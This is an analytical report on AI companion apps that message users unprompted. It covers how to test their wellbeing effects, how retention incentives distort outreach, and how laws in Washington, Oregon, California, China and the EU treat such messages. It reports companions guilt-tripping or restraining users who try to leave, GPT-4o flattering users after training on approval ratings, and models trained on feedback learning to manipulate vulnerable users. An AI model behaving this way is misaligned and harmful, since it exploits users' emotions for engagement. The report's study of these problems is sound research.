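None of these trials varied whether the AI wrote first. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) unintentionally came close. For 21 days, one group chatted with Replika and the other played word games, and the researchers sent both groups reminders, daily in the first week and every three or four days after that. Any effect of the reminders would therefore cancel out when the groups were compared. The studies of Auri and Deco, two companions that send unprompted messages, didn't compare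 users who received them with otherwise similar users who did not.

As of December 2026, no trial appears to have isolated the effect of a companion's check-ins on wellbeing. Claims that check-ins relieve loneliness and claims that they cause dependence are both based on studies of something else.

### Randomising each message

Health researchers already have a method for testing individual prompts. In an ordinary trial, chance assigns each person to a group once. In a micro-randomised trial, chance decides again at every moment when the app could send something. The same person therefore contributes many moments with a prompt and many without. If the chance of sending is always the same, the basic estimate is simple:

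effect of a prompt = average outcome after sending − average outcome after not sending

The classic example is HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk. Klasnja and colleagues (2019), in *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*, gave it to 44 adults for six weeks. Five times a day, at times the user had chosen, the app randomly decided whether to send a suggestion, making up to 210 decisions per person. A suggestion added about 35 steps over the next 30 minutes to an average of 253, an increase of 14% that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Suggestions to go for a walk added more, at 59 steps, or 24%. The effect faded over the six weeks.

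If the researchers had compared only total steps at the end, they might have missed all of this. Stopping after the first week would have led them to greatly overestimate the benefit.

Later systems learn from the results as they go. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella and colleagues, 2025) describes Oralytics, an app that prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. An algorithm raises or lowers the chance of sending each prompt according to how people have responded, but keeps every decision partly random so that researchers can still estimate the prompts' effect. The team planned to follow this with a conventional randomised trial of the whole system.

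Researchers could use the same method to study a companion. Whenever the ordinary rules allowed a check-in with a consenting user, for example after three days of silence, the program would randomly send a message half the time. Researchers would then compare how people felt the next day with and without a message. They would have to exclude messages about possible suicide, since those should not be left to chance.

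It is hard to measure how people feel without contacting them. HeartSteps could count steps without bothering anyone, but asking a silent user about their mood is itself a check-in, so the group meant to receive no check-ins would get one. Sensor data could avoid the question, but they are poor at detecting low mood. The least bad solution is probably for the researchers, not the companion, to send everyone a short survey on fixed days, whether or not they were randomly assigned a check-in. Even then, the trial would measure the effect of a check-in on people who are already getting surveys.

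Randomising individual messages would also reveal little about dependence. A message on Monday may change what the user expects on Thursday, and the habit of waiting for the companion to write could take months to form. Someone who receives half of the possible messages may become just as attached as someone who receives all of them. To detect dependence, researchers would have to randomise people instead, leaving outreach on for some and off for others in an otherwise identical app, and follow both groups for several months.

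Such a trial would need to be large. Suppose that check-ins change loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, as much as two weeks without any AI did. With a single measurement at the end, an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level would require

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.10² = 1,568 people in each group

Measuring loneliness beforehand and several times during the trial would reduce the number of participants needed, but detecting a smaller effect would require many more. For an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, each group would need more than 6,000 people. That is a lot for a university to recruit, but the developer of a companion app with millions of users could do it much more easily. It could switch off unprompted messages for a random group of volunteers and, three months later, ask all the volunteers how they were.

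## Whether engagement incentives distort what companions prioritise

A developer that ran such a trial might find that check-ins bring users back to the app without making them feel better. Its only reason to keep sending them would then be commercial. People who distrust companion AI often suspect that companies already put engagement (how much and how often people use a product) or retention (the share of users who come back after a given time) ahead of users' interests.

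One can test whether engagement incentives distort a companion's priorities by comparing a system rewarded for return visits with one rewarded only for benefiting the user. The incentives are distorting if the first system sends messages that the second would withhold. By this definition, a check-in that both systems would send isn't a distortion, even if it makes the company money.

### What a retention bonus does to the threshold

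In the earlier example, a needed message gained 7 points and an unwanted one lost 3, so the system wrote when the chance that the user needed contact was above 0.30. Suppose the company now adds 2 to the value of every message it sends, because some recipients will open the app. A needed message is then worth 9 and an unwanted one costs only 1:

new threshold = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the user with the unfinished report needs contact. If only the user's interests count, a message is worth 0.2 × 7 − 0.8 × 3 = −1, so the system should not send one. With the bonus, a message is worth 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = +1, so the system sends it, although the user's interests have not changed.

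If r is the bonus, the general formula is

threshold = (C − r) / (C + B)

With these values, each extra point of bonus lowers the threshold by 0.10. At r = 3 the threshold reaches zero, and the system writes even to users who almost certainly don't need a message.

Much smaller bonuses can change a close decision. Writing to all 135 users flagged by the invented detector would leave them 5 points worse off in total. A bonus of 0.04 per message adds 5.4 points to the company's total, which is enough to favour sending the messages. A bonus of 2 brings the company's total to 265 points, while the users are still 5 points worse off.

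All this assumes that the company gains as much from an unwanted message as from a needed one. But unwanted messages may lead people to delete the app. If the company gains 2 from each needed message and loses 1 from each unwanted one, B becomes 9, C becomes 4, and the threshold is 4/13, or 0.31, almost exactly where it started. So whether a retention incentive distorts outreach depends heavily on how unwanted messages affect retention.

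### Targets, training rewards and experiments

A business target can have the same effect as a numerical bonus in the code. If managers want more return visits, a product team may decide that the companion should message users after three days of silence, and the model simply carries out that rule.

Training can also build the engagement incentive into the model itself, for example by rewarding it for getting replies, regardless of its instructions about the user's wellbeing.

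Product experiments can distort what companions prioritise without anyone intending it. In an A/B test, a company gives two groups of users different versions of a product and compares the results. If the company always keeps the version that brings more people back, and needier companions do that, its companions will become needier over time.

These routes need different remedies. Dropping the retention target won't change a model that has already learned to seek replies, and retraining the model won't help for long if the next round of experiments selects for the same behaviour.

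*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists optimising for engagement, commercial incentives and short product-design cycles among the possible causes of harm. It also lists causes that have little to do with retention, such as training data that already contains the harmful behaviour and the wish to make characters believable. Knox and colleagues call their proposed causal links speculative and offer them for others to test.

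A relationship with an AI companion has no natural end. One Replika user worried about what would become of his companion if he could no longer talk to it, and others have described guilt at "abandoning" a companion by leaving the account idle. People often let a friendship fade by writing less, but a companion that sends messages on a timer can keep writing for as long as the account exists. A user who has been silent for three weeks may be finished with the app, but under a retention target, that counts as a failure.

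Knox and colleagues mention that some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and left their owner instead of dying. A company could give its companion a similar ending, but it would be choosing to lose a customer.

### Project Omni

Meta's Project Omni is the clearest public example of unprompted messages meant partly to retain users. In mid-2025, Business Insider reported on leaked guidelines from Alignerr, a data-labelling company that was helping Meta train chatbots to send follow-ups. The chatbots were characters that people create with Meta's AI Studio. According to the guidelines, quoted by Engadget, the project would provide value for users and "ultimately help to improve re-engagement and user retention".

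In the sample message, a character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" wishes the user "a harmonious day", asks about new soundtracks and offers suggestions for a film night. The message is friendly and harmless, but it could be sent whether or not the user needed anything.

The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention* describes the rules for when a chatbot could message a user first. The user had to have sent at least five messages within 14 days, and the chatbot could send only one follow-up if the user didn't answer. It had to avoid controversial or emotional topics unless the user had raised them. Freelancers at Alignerr simulated these messages and rated whether they were relevant, friendly and within the rules.

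The five-message condition selects people who already use the chatbot, whether or not they need contact. If the user with the hard week had written only those two remarks, Omni would not have contacted them, but someone who had spent the week chatting happily about film scores would have qualified. The condition is consistent with a retention tool, though it is also a reasonable way to avoid bothering people who barely know the character. The limit of one follow-up is a restraint, because a company interested only in this month's visits would probably try again.

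Meta confirmed the test to TechCrunch, according to heise's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request*. A spokesperson described the messages as a way for people to keep exploring topics that interested them and have more meaningful conversations. Meta would not comment on whether the chatbots would carry advertising or sponsored answers. It also declined to tell Business Insider which features were already public.

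The guidelines list retention as one of the project's aims, but the same sentence also mentions value for users, so it doesn't show that the retention aim changed which messages the chatbots sent. Finding out would require comparing Omni with a version designed without that aim, and Meta has published no such comparison.

Meta doesn't appear to have announced whether it launched Omni or dropped it. In January, *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that the company had closed its characters to teenagers. In September, Meta (2026) introduced Muse, a personal agent that makes suggestions unprompted and can act on details a person mentioned only once. By late November, some Instagram users could reach it in their direct messages, according to TechRadar's *Meta's Muse just slipped into some Instagram users DMs*. Muse is an assistant, and no public evidence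 connects it with Omni.

### Training on engagement and on approval

Some developers have openly optimised companions for engagement. Knox and colleagues cite the example of XiaoIce, a chatbot with millions of users.

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Chai Research, the company behind the companion app Chai, described training a second model to score possible replies. The training used signals collected automatically from users' behaviour, such as whether they continued the conversation. The chatbot generated several replies and the system discarded the low-scoring ones. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, average conversation length rose by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%.

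So a company can increase return visits by training for them, even with the small language model that Chai used then. The researchers didn't measure wellbeing, and the extra visits could have come from better conversation, clinginess or both.

The study was about replies, but a developer could easily apply its method to outreach. They could generate several possible check-ins, include sending nothing as another option, and score each option by the chance that the user opens the app that day. Sending nothing would almost never score highest, because a user who receives no message has one less reason to open the app.

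Meta describes a related system for its Horizon store. When the system selects notifications, it predicts, among other things, how likely each one is to "attract your engagement". The store isn't a companion, and customers presumably expect a store to advertise. But a company would need little new technology to rank a companion's messages in the same way.

Rewarding a model for users' approval, rather than for their return visits, can also distort what it prioritises. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

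OpenAI added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the problem, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

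Product experiments then failed to reveal the error. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI launched it because it did well in A/B tests. Users in those tests evidently liked the behaviour that the company withdrew days later.

The episode shows that a reward for approval can override other aims even when the company doesn't intend it to. It doesn't show that OpenAI wanted people to spend longer with ChatGPT, and it had nothing to do with unprompted messages. Ratings would be an even worse guide for check-ins, since people who swipe a message away usually leave no rating. A companion trained on the ratings it did get would learn mainly from users who were pleased or annoyed enough to respond.

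In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. Real people may be harder to manipulate. But if a companion did this, average satisfaction would barely change, and the affected users might give it the highest ratings.

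### What six apps did when users said goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), the largest study of companions pressing users to stay, examined how companions reply when users say goodbye. It tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and the wellness app Flourish. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say something like "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all, and two of the researchers judged which were manipulative.

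The share of replies that were manipulative was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish produced none. The headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and the rate across all 1,200 replies, including Flourish's, was 31%.

The researchers sorted these replies into six tactics and tested five of them on people. In one experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye when told to. The companion replied, at random, with either a plain goodbye or one of the tactics, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

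| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Saying it is too soon to leave | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Claiming to be hurt or abandoned | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| Pressing for an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
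| Hinting at something the user will miss | "I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Physical restraint, in role-play | "No, you're not going" | 13.4% | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | – | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics. The plain goodbye in the quitting experiment was more neutral: "Okay. That's all for now."

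The hint was by far the most effective at keeping people in the conversation. Those who received it stayed for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 after a plain goodbye, and sent 3.60 messages instead of 0.23. Messages increased more than fourteenfold, but people stayed less than a minute and a half longer. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

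People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. In that further experiment, the hint raised their curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but didn't change how much they expected to enjoy carrying on. With the other tactics, some of the extra messages came from anger. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written again after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite. One person reassured the companion, "You have been more than enough."

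These results are a serious problem for treating engagement as a measure of benefit, because the number of messages rose while people were trying to leave. However, the setting was artificial. The researchers decided when participants said goodbye, so participants weren't ending the conversation for reasons of their own.

The audit is weaker evidence about why the apps behave this way. De Freitas and colleagues argue that the contrast with Flourish reflects the apps' different purposes, but Flourish also differs in its model, its users and the kind of character it presents. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the team talked to popular characters, some of which may have been designed to be possessive. A model could also have learned the behaviour from fiction, where lovers often beg each other to stay.

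The frequencies don't look carefully optimised for engagement either. The hint kept people longest and lost the least goodwill, yet it was only the fourth most common tactic. Chai, whose makers had published a method for increasing retention two years earlier, had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. Perhaps Chai had changed its system by then, or training for long conversations doesn't produce clingy farewells.

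The rate of manipulation also depends on how it is defined. A human friend might say "You're leaving already?" without trying to manipulate anyone, and excluding that tactic would lower the rate in the five apps from 37% to roughly 25%. But participants in the quitting experiment rated even this reply as more manipulative than a neutral one.

A user who says goodbye is still in the app, whereas a check-in reaches someone who has already left. In the three sets of chatbot conversations the team analysed, 11% to 23% contained a farewell, so most people left without one. A company that wanted to influence those people would have to message them later. The hint could become a notification with little change ("There's something I meant to tell you on Monday"), and a user who has put their phone away might find it harder to ignore than "How are you?". Nobody has tested whether the hint works as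 well three days later.

### When coming back is a good sign

People can also return to a companion because it helps them. If a check-in helps someone through a bad evening, they have a good reason to open the app the next time they feel low. A companion that nobody returned to would probably not be helping many people, so a developer who ignored retention altogether would lose useful information.

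But attachment can grow while enjoyment falls, as in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, and retention figures don't separate it from usefulness.

A stronger defence of companies is that manipulation is bad for business, so a company that wants to keep its users should train it out. De Freitas and colleagues found that pleas and restraint made people much more inclined to quit and to warn others. After the experiment with live conversations, one participant posted a screenshot on Reddit, where others called the companion "clingy" and compared it to toxic relationships.

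That protection fails against the hint, the tactic that kept people longest, because it produced no detectable rise in their intention to quit. A company that tested all five tactics and kept the most profitable would drop the crude ones and keep the hint. Even for the crude ones, the figures are based on what people said about an app they had only imagined. Someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year may put up with much more.

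The length of an experiment can also change its result. In *Notifications: Why Less Is More* (2022), analysts at Facebook described a test in which some users received only a few, more relevant notifications. These users visited less at first, but over about a year their satisfaction and use of the app rose. A team that had stopped after two weeks would have concluded that more notifications were better. Knox and colleagues' worry about short product cycles applies here, because a company that measures too soon can distort what its companion prioritises even when its long-term interests don't conflict with the user's.

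### Advertising, subscriptions and purchases

A companion app's business model determines which return visits make money. An app funded by advertising earns money from extra time in the app, even if the user spends it arguing with a character. A subscription brings in the same amount whether the user opens the app twice a day or twice a month. Since every conversation adds computing costs, the most profitable subscriber may be one who rarely writes.

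Subscriptions don't remove the incentive but concentrate it around when people decide whether to renew. Suppose a return visit is worth 0.2 points to the company for most of the month but 3 points in the week before payment is due. With C = 3 and B = 7, the threshold is 0.28 for most of the month and zero in that last week. Outsiders can check whether a companion writes more often just before a billing date. People have no particular reason to be sadder then, so concern for the user would be a poor explanation for an increase.

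In-app purchases also create an incentive to send messages that lead to sales. A companion that offers a paid outfit or picture after a user's hard week could be taking advantage of the low mood it is supposed to relieve.

The six-app audit allows only a crude comparison. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertising, and 43% of their replies to farewells were manipulative, compared with 29% for Replika and Character.ai. But Chai had the lowest rate of the five. All five sold premium features, so none relied purely on advertising or subscriptions. Flourish had neither advertising nor premium features at the time and is a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its legal charter. A single app isn't enough to show that its legal form or lack of sales explains why its replies differed.

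*Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* (Roytburg, 2025) reported an expert's prediction that bots designed to keep people talking would come next. With Muse, however, Meta has promised not to share people's conversations with its advertising systems. Most of what Muse does is free, and people who want more can subscribe.

That promise removes only one kind of incentive. According to Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel*, users who link Ticketmaster or OpenTable accounts can get messages about concerts and restaurants that Muse predicts might interest them, and can book with one click. A concert message may delight a fan of the band, but it could be a bad idea for someone who has just told the agent that money is tight, whether or not the message used any advertising data.

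### Withholding the disputed messages

A company could test the distortion claim directly by examining the messages that only one of two rules would send. The first rule would count only the user's interests and send a message when the user's estimated need is above 0.30. The second would also count the retention bonus and send a message when estimated need is above 0.10. Only the second rule would send a message when estimated need is between those thresholds.

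The company would then randomly divide consenting users into two groups. For three months, one group would receive these disputed messages and the other would not. Both groups would get the messages that both rules support. As in the message-by-message trial proposed earlier, the experiment would exclude messages about possible suicide, and all participants would get wellbeing surveys on fixed dates.

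Return visits need careful counting because tapping a notification counts as a visit. A better measure would be whether people open the app on days when it sends no message, and whether they still use it a month after the disputed messages stop.

| Return visits among people who got the messages | Their wellbeing | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | The messages helped, and the stricter rule was too cautious |
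| Higher | The same or lower | The company gained and users didn't, as the distortion claim predicts |
| The same or lower | Lower | The messages were bad for both |
| The same or lower | Higher | The messages helped, but a company focused on retention might drop them |

In the top row, the company's incentive would have corrected a mistake. An honest developer could easily set C too high. Testing the second row would again require a large trial, because a small one could show "no difference" in wellbeing even if there were real harm. Researchers should also report results separately for very lonely or heavily attached users, who could be doing worse while the average stays level.

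Such a trial would show that the messages benefit the company but harm users, but not how the incentive got into the system. To find out, the developer could replay 1,000 recorded periods of user silence through the software without sending any messages. It would count the messages the software proposed, then remove every rule and instruction meant to increase return visits and count again. Next, it would restore those rules and instructions, swap in a copy of the model from before its engagement training, and count a third time. To see the effect of product experiments, the developer could check its own records, which should show how often the winning version sent more messages and which measure decided the winner.

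If the count fell only when the developer swapped the model, rewriting the companion's instructions to be more considerate would do little good.

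## What the law requires and forbids

Few laws on companion AI address a company's reasons for sending a message, which those tests would reveal. Most of the rules apply to conversations already under way. They cover, for example, whether users know they are talking to software and what the companion does if someone mentions suicide. Some also affect messages that users didn't ask for, mainly when the user is under 18.

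The table shows how four laws apply to one message. The user with the unfinished report has been silent for three days, and the companion writes, "It sounded like a hard week. I'm here if you want to talk."

| Law | In force from | If the user is an adult | If the user is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | No rule against it | No rule against it |
| China's Interim Measures | July 2026 | Allowed, unless it is part of an effort to make the user dependent | Banned if the companion plays a partner or relative, otherwise subject to child-safety settings |
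| Washington's HB 2225 | January 2027 | No rule against it | Probably something the company must try to prevent |
| Oregon's SB 1546 | January 2027 | No rule against it | No rule against it, but guilt and simulated neediness are restricted |

### Washington's rule on prompting minors to return

The final text of Washington's law, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026), covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship across several interactions, whether or not they make contact first. It exempts some business tools, video game characters, voice assistants and teaching software.

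The rule most relevant to check-ins applies if the operator (the business that makes the companion available) knows that a user is under 18, or if the companion is directed at minors. The operator must then take reasonable measures to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship. The law lists eight examples, starting with "reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship". Others include excessive praise, imitating a romantic partner and suggesting that the minor needs to come back often.

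If the company messages a 15-year-old about a school report purely out of concern, "I'm here if you want to talk" still invites the user to return for emotional support. Good intentions may be no defence. Three of the law's eight examples cover only things "designed to" have a bad effect, such as praise designed to foster attachment, but the example about returning has no such condition. However, all eight are examples of manipulation, so a court might first ask whether a single kind message manipulates anyone. No court has decided this, because the law is not yet in force. The stricter reading fits the wording better, and a cautious company will probably follow it.

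Small changes in wording could matter a lot. "Your history report is due tomorrow" prompts the user to work, not to come back for comfort. "Could you tell your sister about it?" directs them to someone else. But the law makes no exception when a 15-year-old has asked the companion to check on them, or when a parent has agreed to it, so a teenager who arranged a check-in before a difficult day might not get it.

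*Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), an earlier version of the law, required operators to prohibit these techniques outright, but legislators softened the rule before passing it, and the final text requires reasonable measures to prevent them. A single message that uses one of these techniques would not necessarily break the law if the operator had made a proper effort to prevent it. A gate that blocks unprompted emotional messages to known minors would be easy to defend as a reasonable measure. An instruction in the model's prompt would be harder to defend if the operator had never checked how often the model follows it.

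The earlier version also defined "knows" to include an operator's own inferences about age, including those it makes for advertising. The final text does not define the word. A 15-year-old who has never given their age may therefore have less protection, unless the companion is directed at minors.

None of these limits on engagement applies to adults, so a company could send an adult the same message every day. The company would still have to disclose, at the beginning of each interaction and at least every three hours during it, that the companion is not human. If the message counts as the beginning of an interaction, the disclosure would have to come with it.

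### Oregon's definition and systems that only reply

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) includes outreach in its definition of a companion. A system counts only if its design simulates a relationship by remembering earlier interactions, keeping up a dialogue about personal matters, and asking "unprompted or unsolicited questions" about emotional topics. A question doesn't count if it responds directly to something the user has said.

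A system that only replies can fall outside Oregon's definition of a companion. But it can still meet the definition if it raises emotional subjects by itself, because a reply can include an unprompted question. If the user asks for a synonym for "important" and the system adds, "Have you been sleeping badly?", that question is unprompted. If the user mentions a hard week and the system asks what made it hard, the question is a direct response.

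A system that never checks in on users would fall outside the law, even if somebody had treated it as a partner for years. The law would not require it to detect suicidal thoughts, although people could confide in it just as much. A developer could remove check-ins to avoid that requirement. An earlier version of Washington's law had nearly the same three-part definition, but legislators replaced it with a broader one.

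Oregon's wording also concerns how a system is designed, not how each user sets it up. Nomi therefore probably still counts as a companion in the legal sense when a user leaves proactive messages off, because the company built and offers the feature.

Oregon's limits on engagement protect users whom the operator knows, or has reason to believe, are minors. A remark about a tenth-grade history teacher might be reason enough. The operator must take reasonable measures to prevent three things:

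- a system of rewards or affirmations meant to reinforce behaviour or maximise time with the companion
- simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment, or other appeals to guilt or sympathy, when the user wants to end a conversation, cut down or delete the account
- serious misstatements about what the companion is, what it can do or how it was trained

None of these mentions check-ins. If the 15-year-old writes, "I'm trying to use this less," the companion is not allowed to reply that it will be lonely. Asking "How are you?" the next morning seems to be allowed, even though it ignores what the user said. A separate provision covers statements that simulate emotional dependence on the user, so "I've been lost without you" would be risky at any time.

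The rule on rewards depends on purpose, so a company's internal documents would be important evidence. A single kind message is hardly a system of rewards, but praise sent at unpredictable times to draw a teenager back could be. If a product plan gave retention as the reason for the messages, as the leaked guidelines for Meta's Project Omni did in part, the company would struggle to argue that they were only meant to be friendly.

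In Oregon, people who suffer a loss or other injury from a violation can recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Washington treats violations as unfair business practices under its Consumer Protection Act. This allows private lawsuits but sets no fixed amount of damages, according to *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026).

### California and the duty to respond in a crisis

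California's SB 243 requires a companion to disclose that it is AI if a reasonable person might be misled. It must also remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break. Gluck lists no restriction on engagement techniques in the law, and Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) likewise contrasts the California law with the stronger rules in those two states.

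SB 243 doesn't limit how often a companion can write first or require the user's permission for it to do so. The three-hour reminder suits a teenager who talks all evening, but a companion that sends four short messages over three days would never trigger it. Gluck notes that the law doesn't define a "continuing" interaction or specify how long a pause must be to restart the three hours. The law does bar a companion from engaging with users unless the operator has a protocol for suicidal content, and sending a check-in presumably counts as engaging.

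All three states require companions to refer users of any age to crisis services if they express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The duty depends on what the user expresses, so a hard week and three days of silence don't trigger it. Washington's protocol must also cover eating disorders. Oregon's must link to the national 988 crisis line, but can offer users under 25 a youth line instead.

None of the three laws clearly requires a companion to write again to a user who mentions suicide once, receives a crisis line number and then goes silent. Oregon requires "additional intervention" if the user continues to express suicidal thoughts after the referral, but Gluck observes that the law doesn't define the term, and a user who has gone silent isn't continuing to express them. The laws therefore leave follow-up to the company, even though the moral case for contact is strongest here.

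If that user is 15 and lives in Washington, the company might hesitate to follow up because of the rule on prompting minors to return. The company can meet both duties if it words the message carefully. It can send "Are you safe? You can call or text 988 now," which directs the user to a crisis service, instead of "Come back and talk to me," which directs them to the companion. The rule would have been better with an exception for crises.

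### China's rules for users of every age

China's Interim Measures apply to services that simulate a person's character and provide continuing emotional interaction. The final text, in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), has no article on unprompted messages, but several of its rules affect them. Most of these rules protect adults too.

Article 8 prohibits pandering to users so much that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. City-Yuwa's wording links the two harms, so dependence that damages no relationship might not count. In Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026), either harm is enough, which would make the ban broader. Under Article 10, a provider may not make it a goal of its service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. A company may still set a target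 for return visits, but not one that it meets by making people dependent.

One sympathetic message to the adult with the report breaks neither article. Article 19 requires providers to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave and forbids them from obstructing the exit by prolonging the interaction. This would cover the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found, whatever the user's age. But a user who goes silent hasn't asked to leave, and it is unclear whether a message three days after a proper goodbye would count as obstruction.

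Under the Measures, the 15-year-old cannot have a virtual partner or relative. It is less clear whether the ban on "virtual intimate relationships" covers a virtual friend. If it doesn't, the friend could send the message without parental consent, which the Measures require only for children under 14. But once the provider identifies the user as a minor, it must switch them to a minor mode or take other prescribed steps. Minor mode must include time-limit settings, and guardians must be able to receive safety alerts and block particular characters.

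Just Security describes how this works in Maoxiang, a companion app from ByteDance. According to a Beijing Daily investigation, minor mode leaves only four characters: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a classical Chinese tutor. In this mode, the homework helper might still bring up the unfinished report with the 15-year-old.

### The privacy cost of watching for distress

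If a provider in China finds that a user is having extreme emotional swings, it must promptly produce calming content and encourage them to seek help. If the user clearly shows signs of suicide, self-harm or another threat to life, or is suffering a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly contact their guardian or emergency contact. If a user has had a hard week but shown none of these signs, the provider has no duty to message them or call anyone.

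The final text is less intrusive than the December 2025 draft. It drops the requirements that companies assess users' emotions and dependence, and that a human take over when someone explicitly mentions suicide. But providers must still identify safety risks promptly and warn people who show signs of excessive dependence, which they can't do without monitoring users. In July, Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, still summarised the rules as requiring platforms to "detect emotional distress".

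Software has to check every user's private conversations to find the few people in danger. Users must also register and give their age and, where necessary, details of a guardian or emergency contact. The contact an adult names could be the person they didn't want to tell, and since even good detectors raise many false alarms, some calls would be about users who aren't in danger. The requirement that the danger be clearly shown should limit such calls, as long as companies don't treat silence or low mood as a clear sign.

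The Measures bar providers from passing conversation data to third parties without a legal basis or the user's explicit consent, and require separate consent for training models on sensitive personal data. Users can copy and delete their chat history, but it is uncertain whether deletion also covers the provider's estimate of how distressed or dependent they are. That estimate is the record most likely to affect later messages.

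Some kinds of monitoring are more invasive than others. A company can count hours of use without reading any conversations, and the Measures already require a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. The company could also run a check on the user's phone for explicit statements of danger, and send nothing to its servers unless it found one. Inferring a mood from every conversation is much more intrusive, and the duty to act on clear signs of danger doesn't seem to require it.

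The law has also led companies to shut down characters that users had built. Just Security reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, did so around 15 July after about ten days' notice, but left general-purpose features running. Some users mourned characters modelled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved. The fines are too small to explain such caution, since Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at about $30,000. But regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service.

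### New York, the US federal government and the European Union

New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, includes unprompted emotional questions in its definition of an AI companion, as Oregon's does. Just Security describes its main duties as detecting suicidal thoughts, referring users to crisis services and reminding them that they are talking to a computer. These duties apply to both minors and adults, but they do not require a companion to check on a user who has had a hard week and been silent for three days.

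In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions and how they limit harm to children and teenagers. It also asked how they make money from user engagement, so the answers could reveal whether retention targets influence outreach. The inquiry gathers facts and doesn't itself forbid anything, and Just Security found that nearly a year later it had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

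The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors. The 15-year-old would lose the companion entirely, including its check-ins. For the adult, the bill as introduced mainly requires age verification and disclosure that the chatbot isn't human.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) bans manipulative techniques that seriously distort the decisions of adults or children and are likely to cause significant harm. An ordinary check-in falls far short of that threshold. The Act treats a system as "emotion recognition" only if it uses biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The extra duties for emotion recognition therefore apply to a companion that infers sadness from the user's voice, but not to one that infers it from typed words or silence.

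In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, while allowing 13- to 15-year-olds to use them with parental consent. The age limit would not determine when a companion could message its users. The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, and its 2025 consultation covered addictive design. A rule on addictive design could affect notifications to adults too.

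### Are the rules too vague?

Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), written before the final amendments, criticized the bill's definitions and requirements as vague and called for objective, testable rules based on concrete product features. Washington's first example supports the complaint, since a company can't easily tell whether "How did the week end?" prompts a teenager to return for emotional support. Replacing a flat ban with "reasonable measures" made the rule more lenient without clarifying it.

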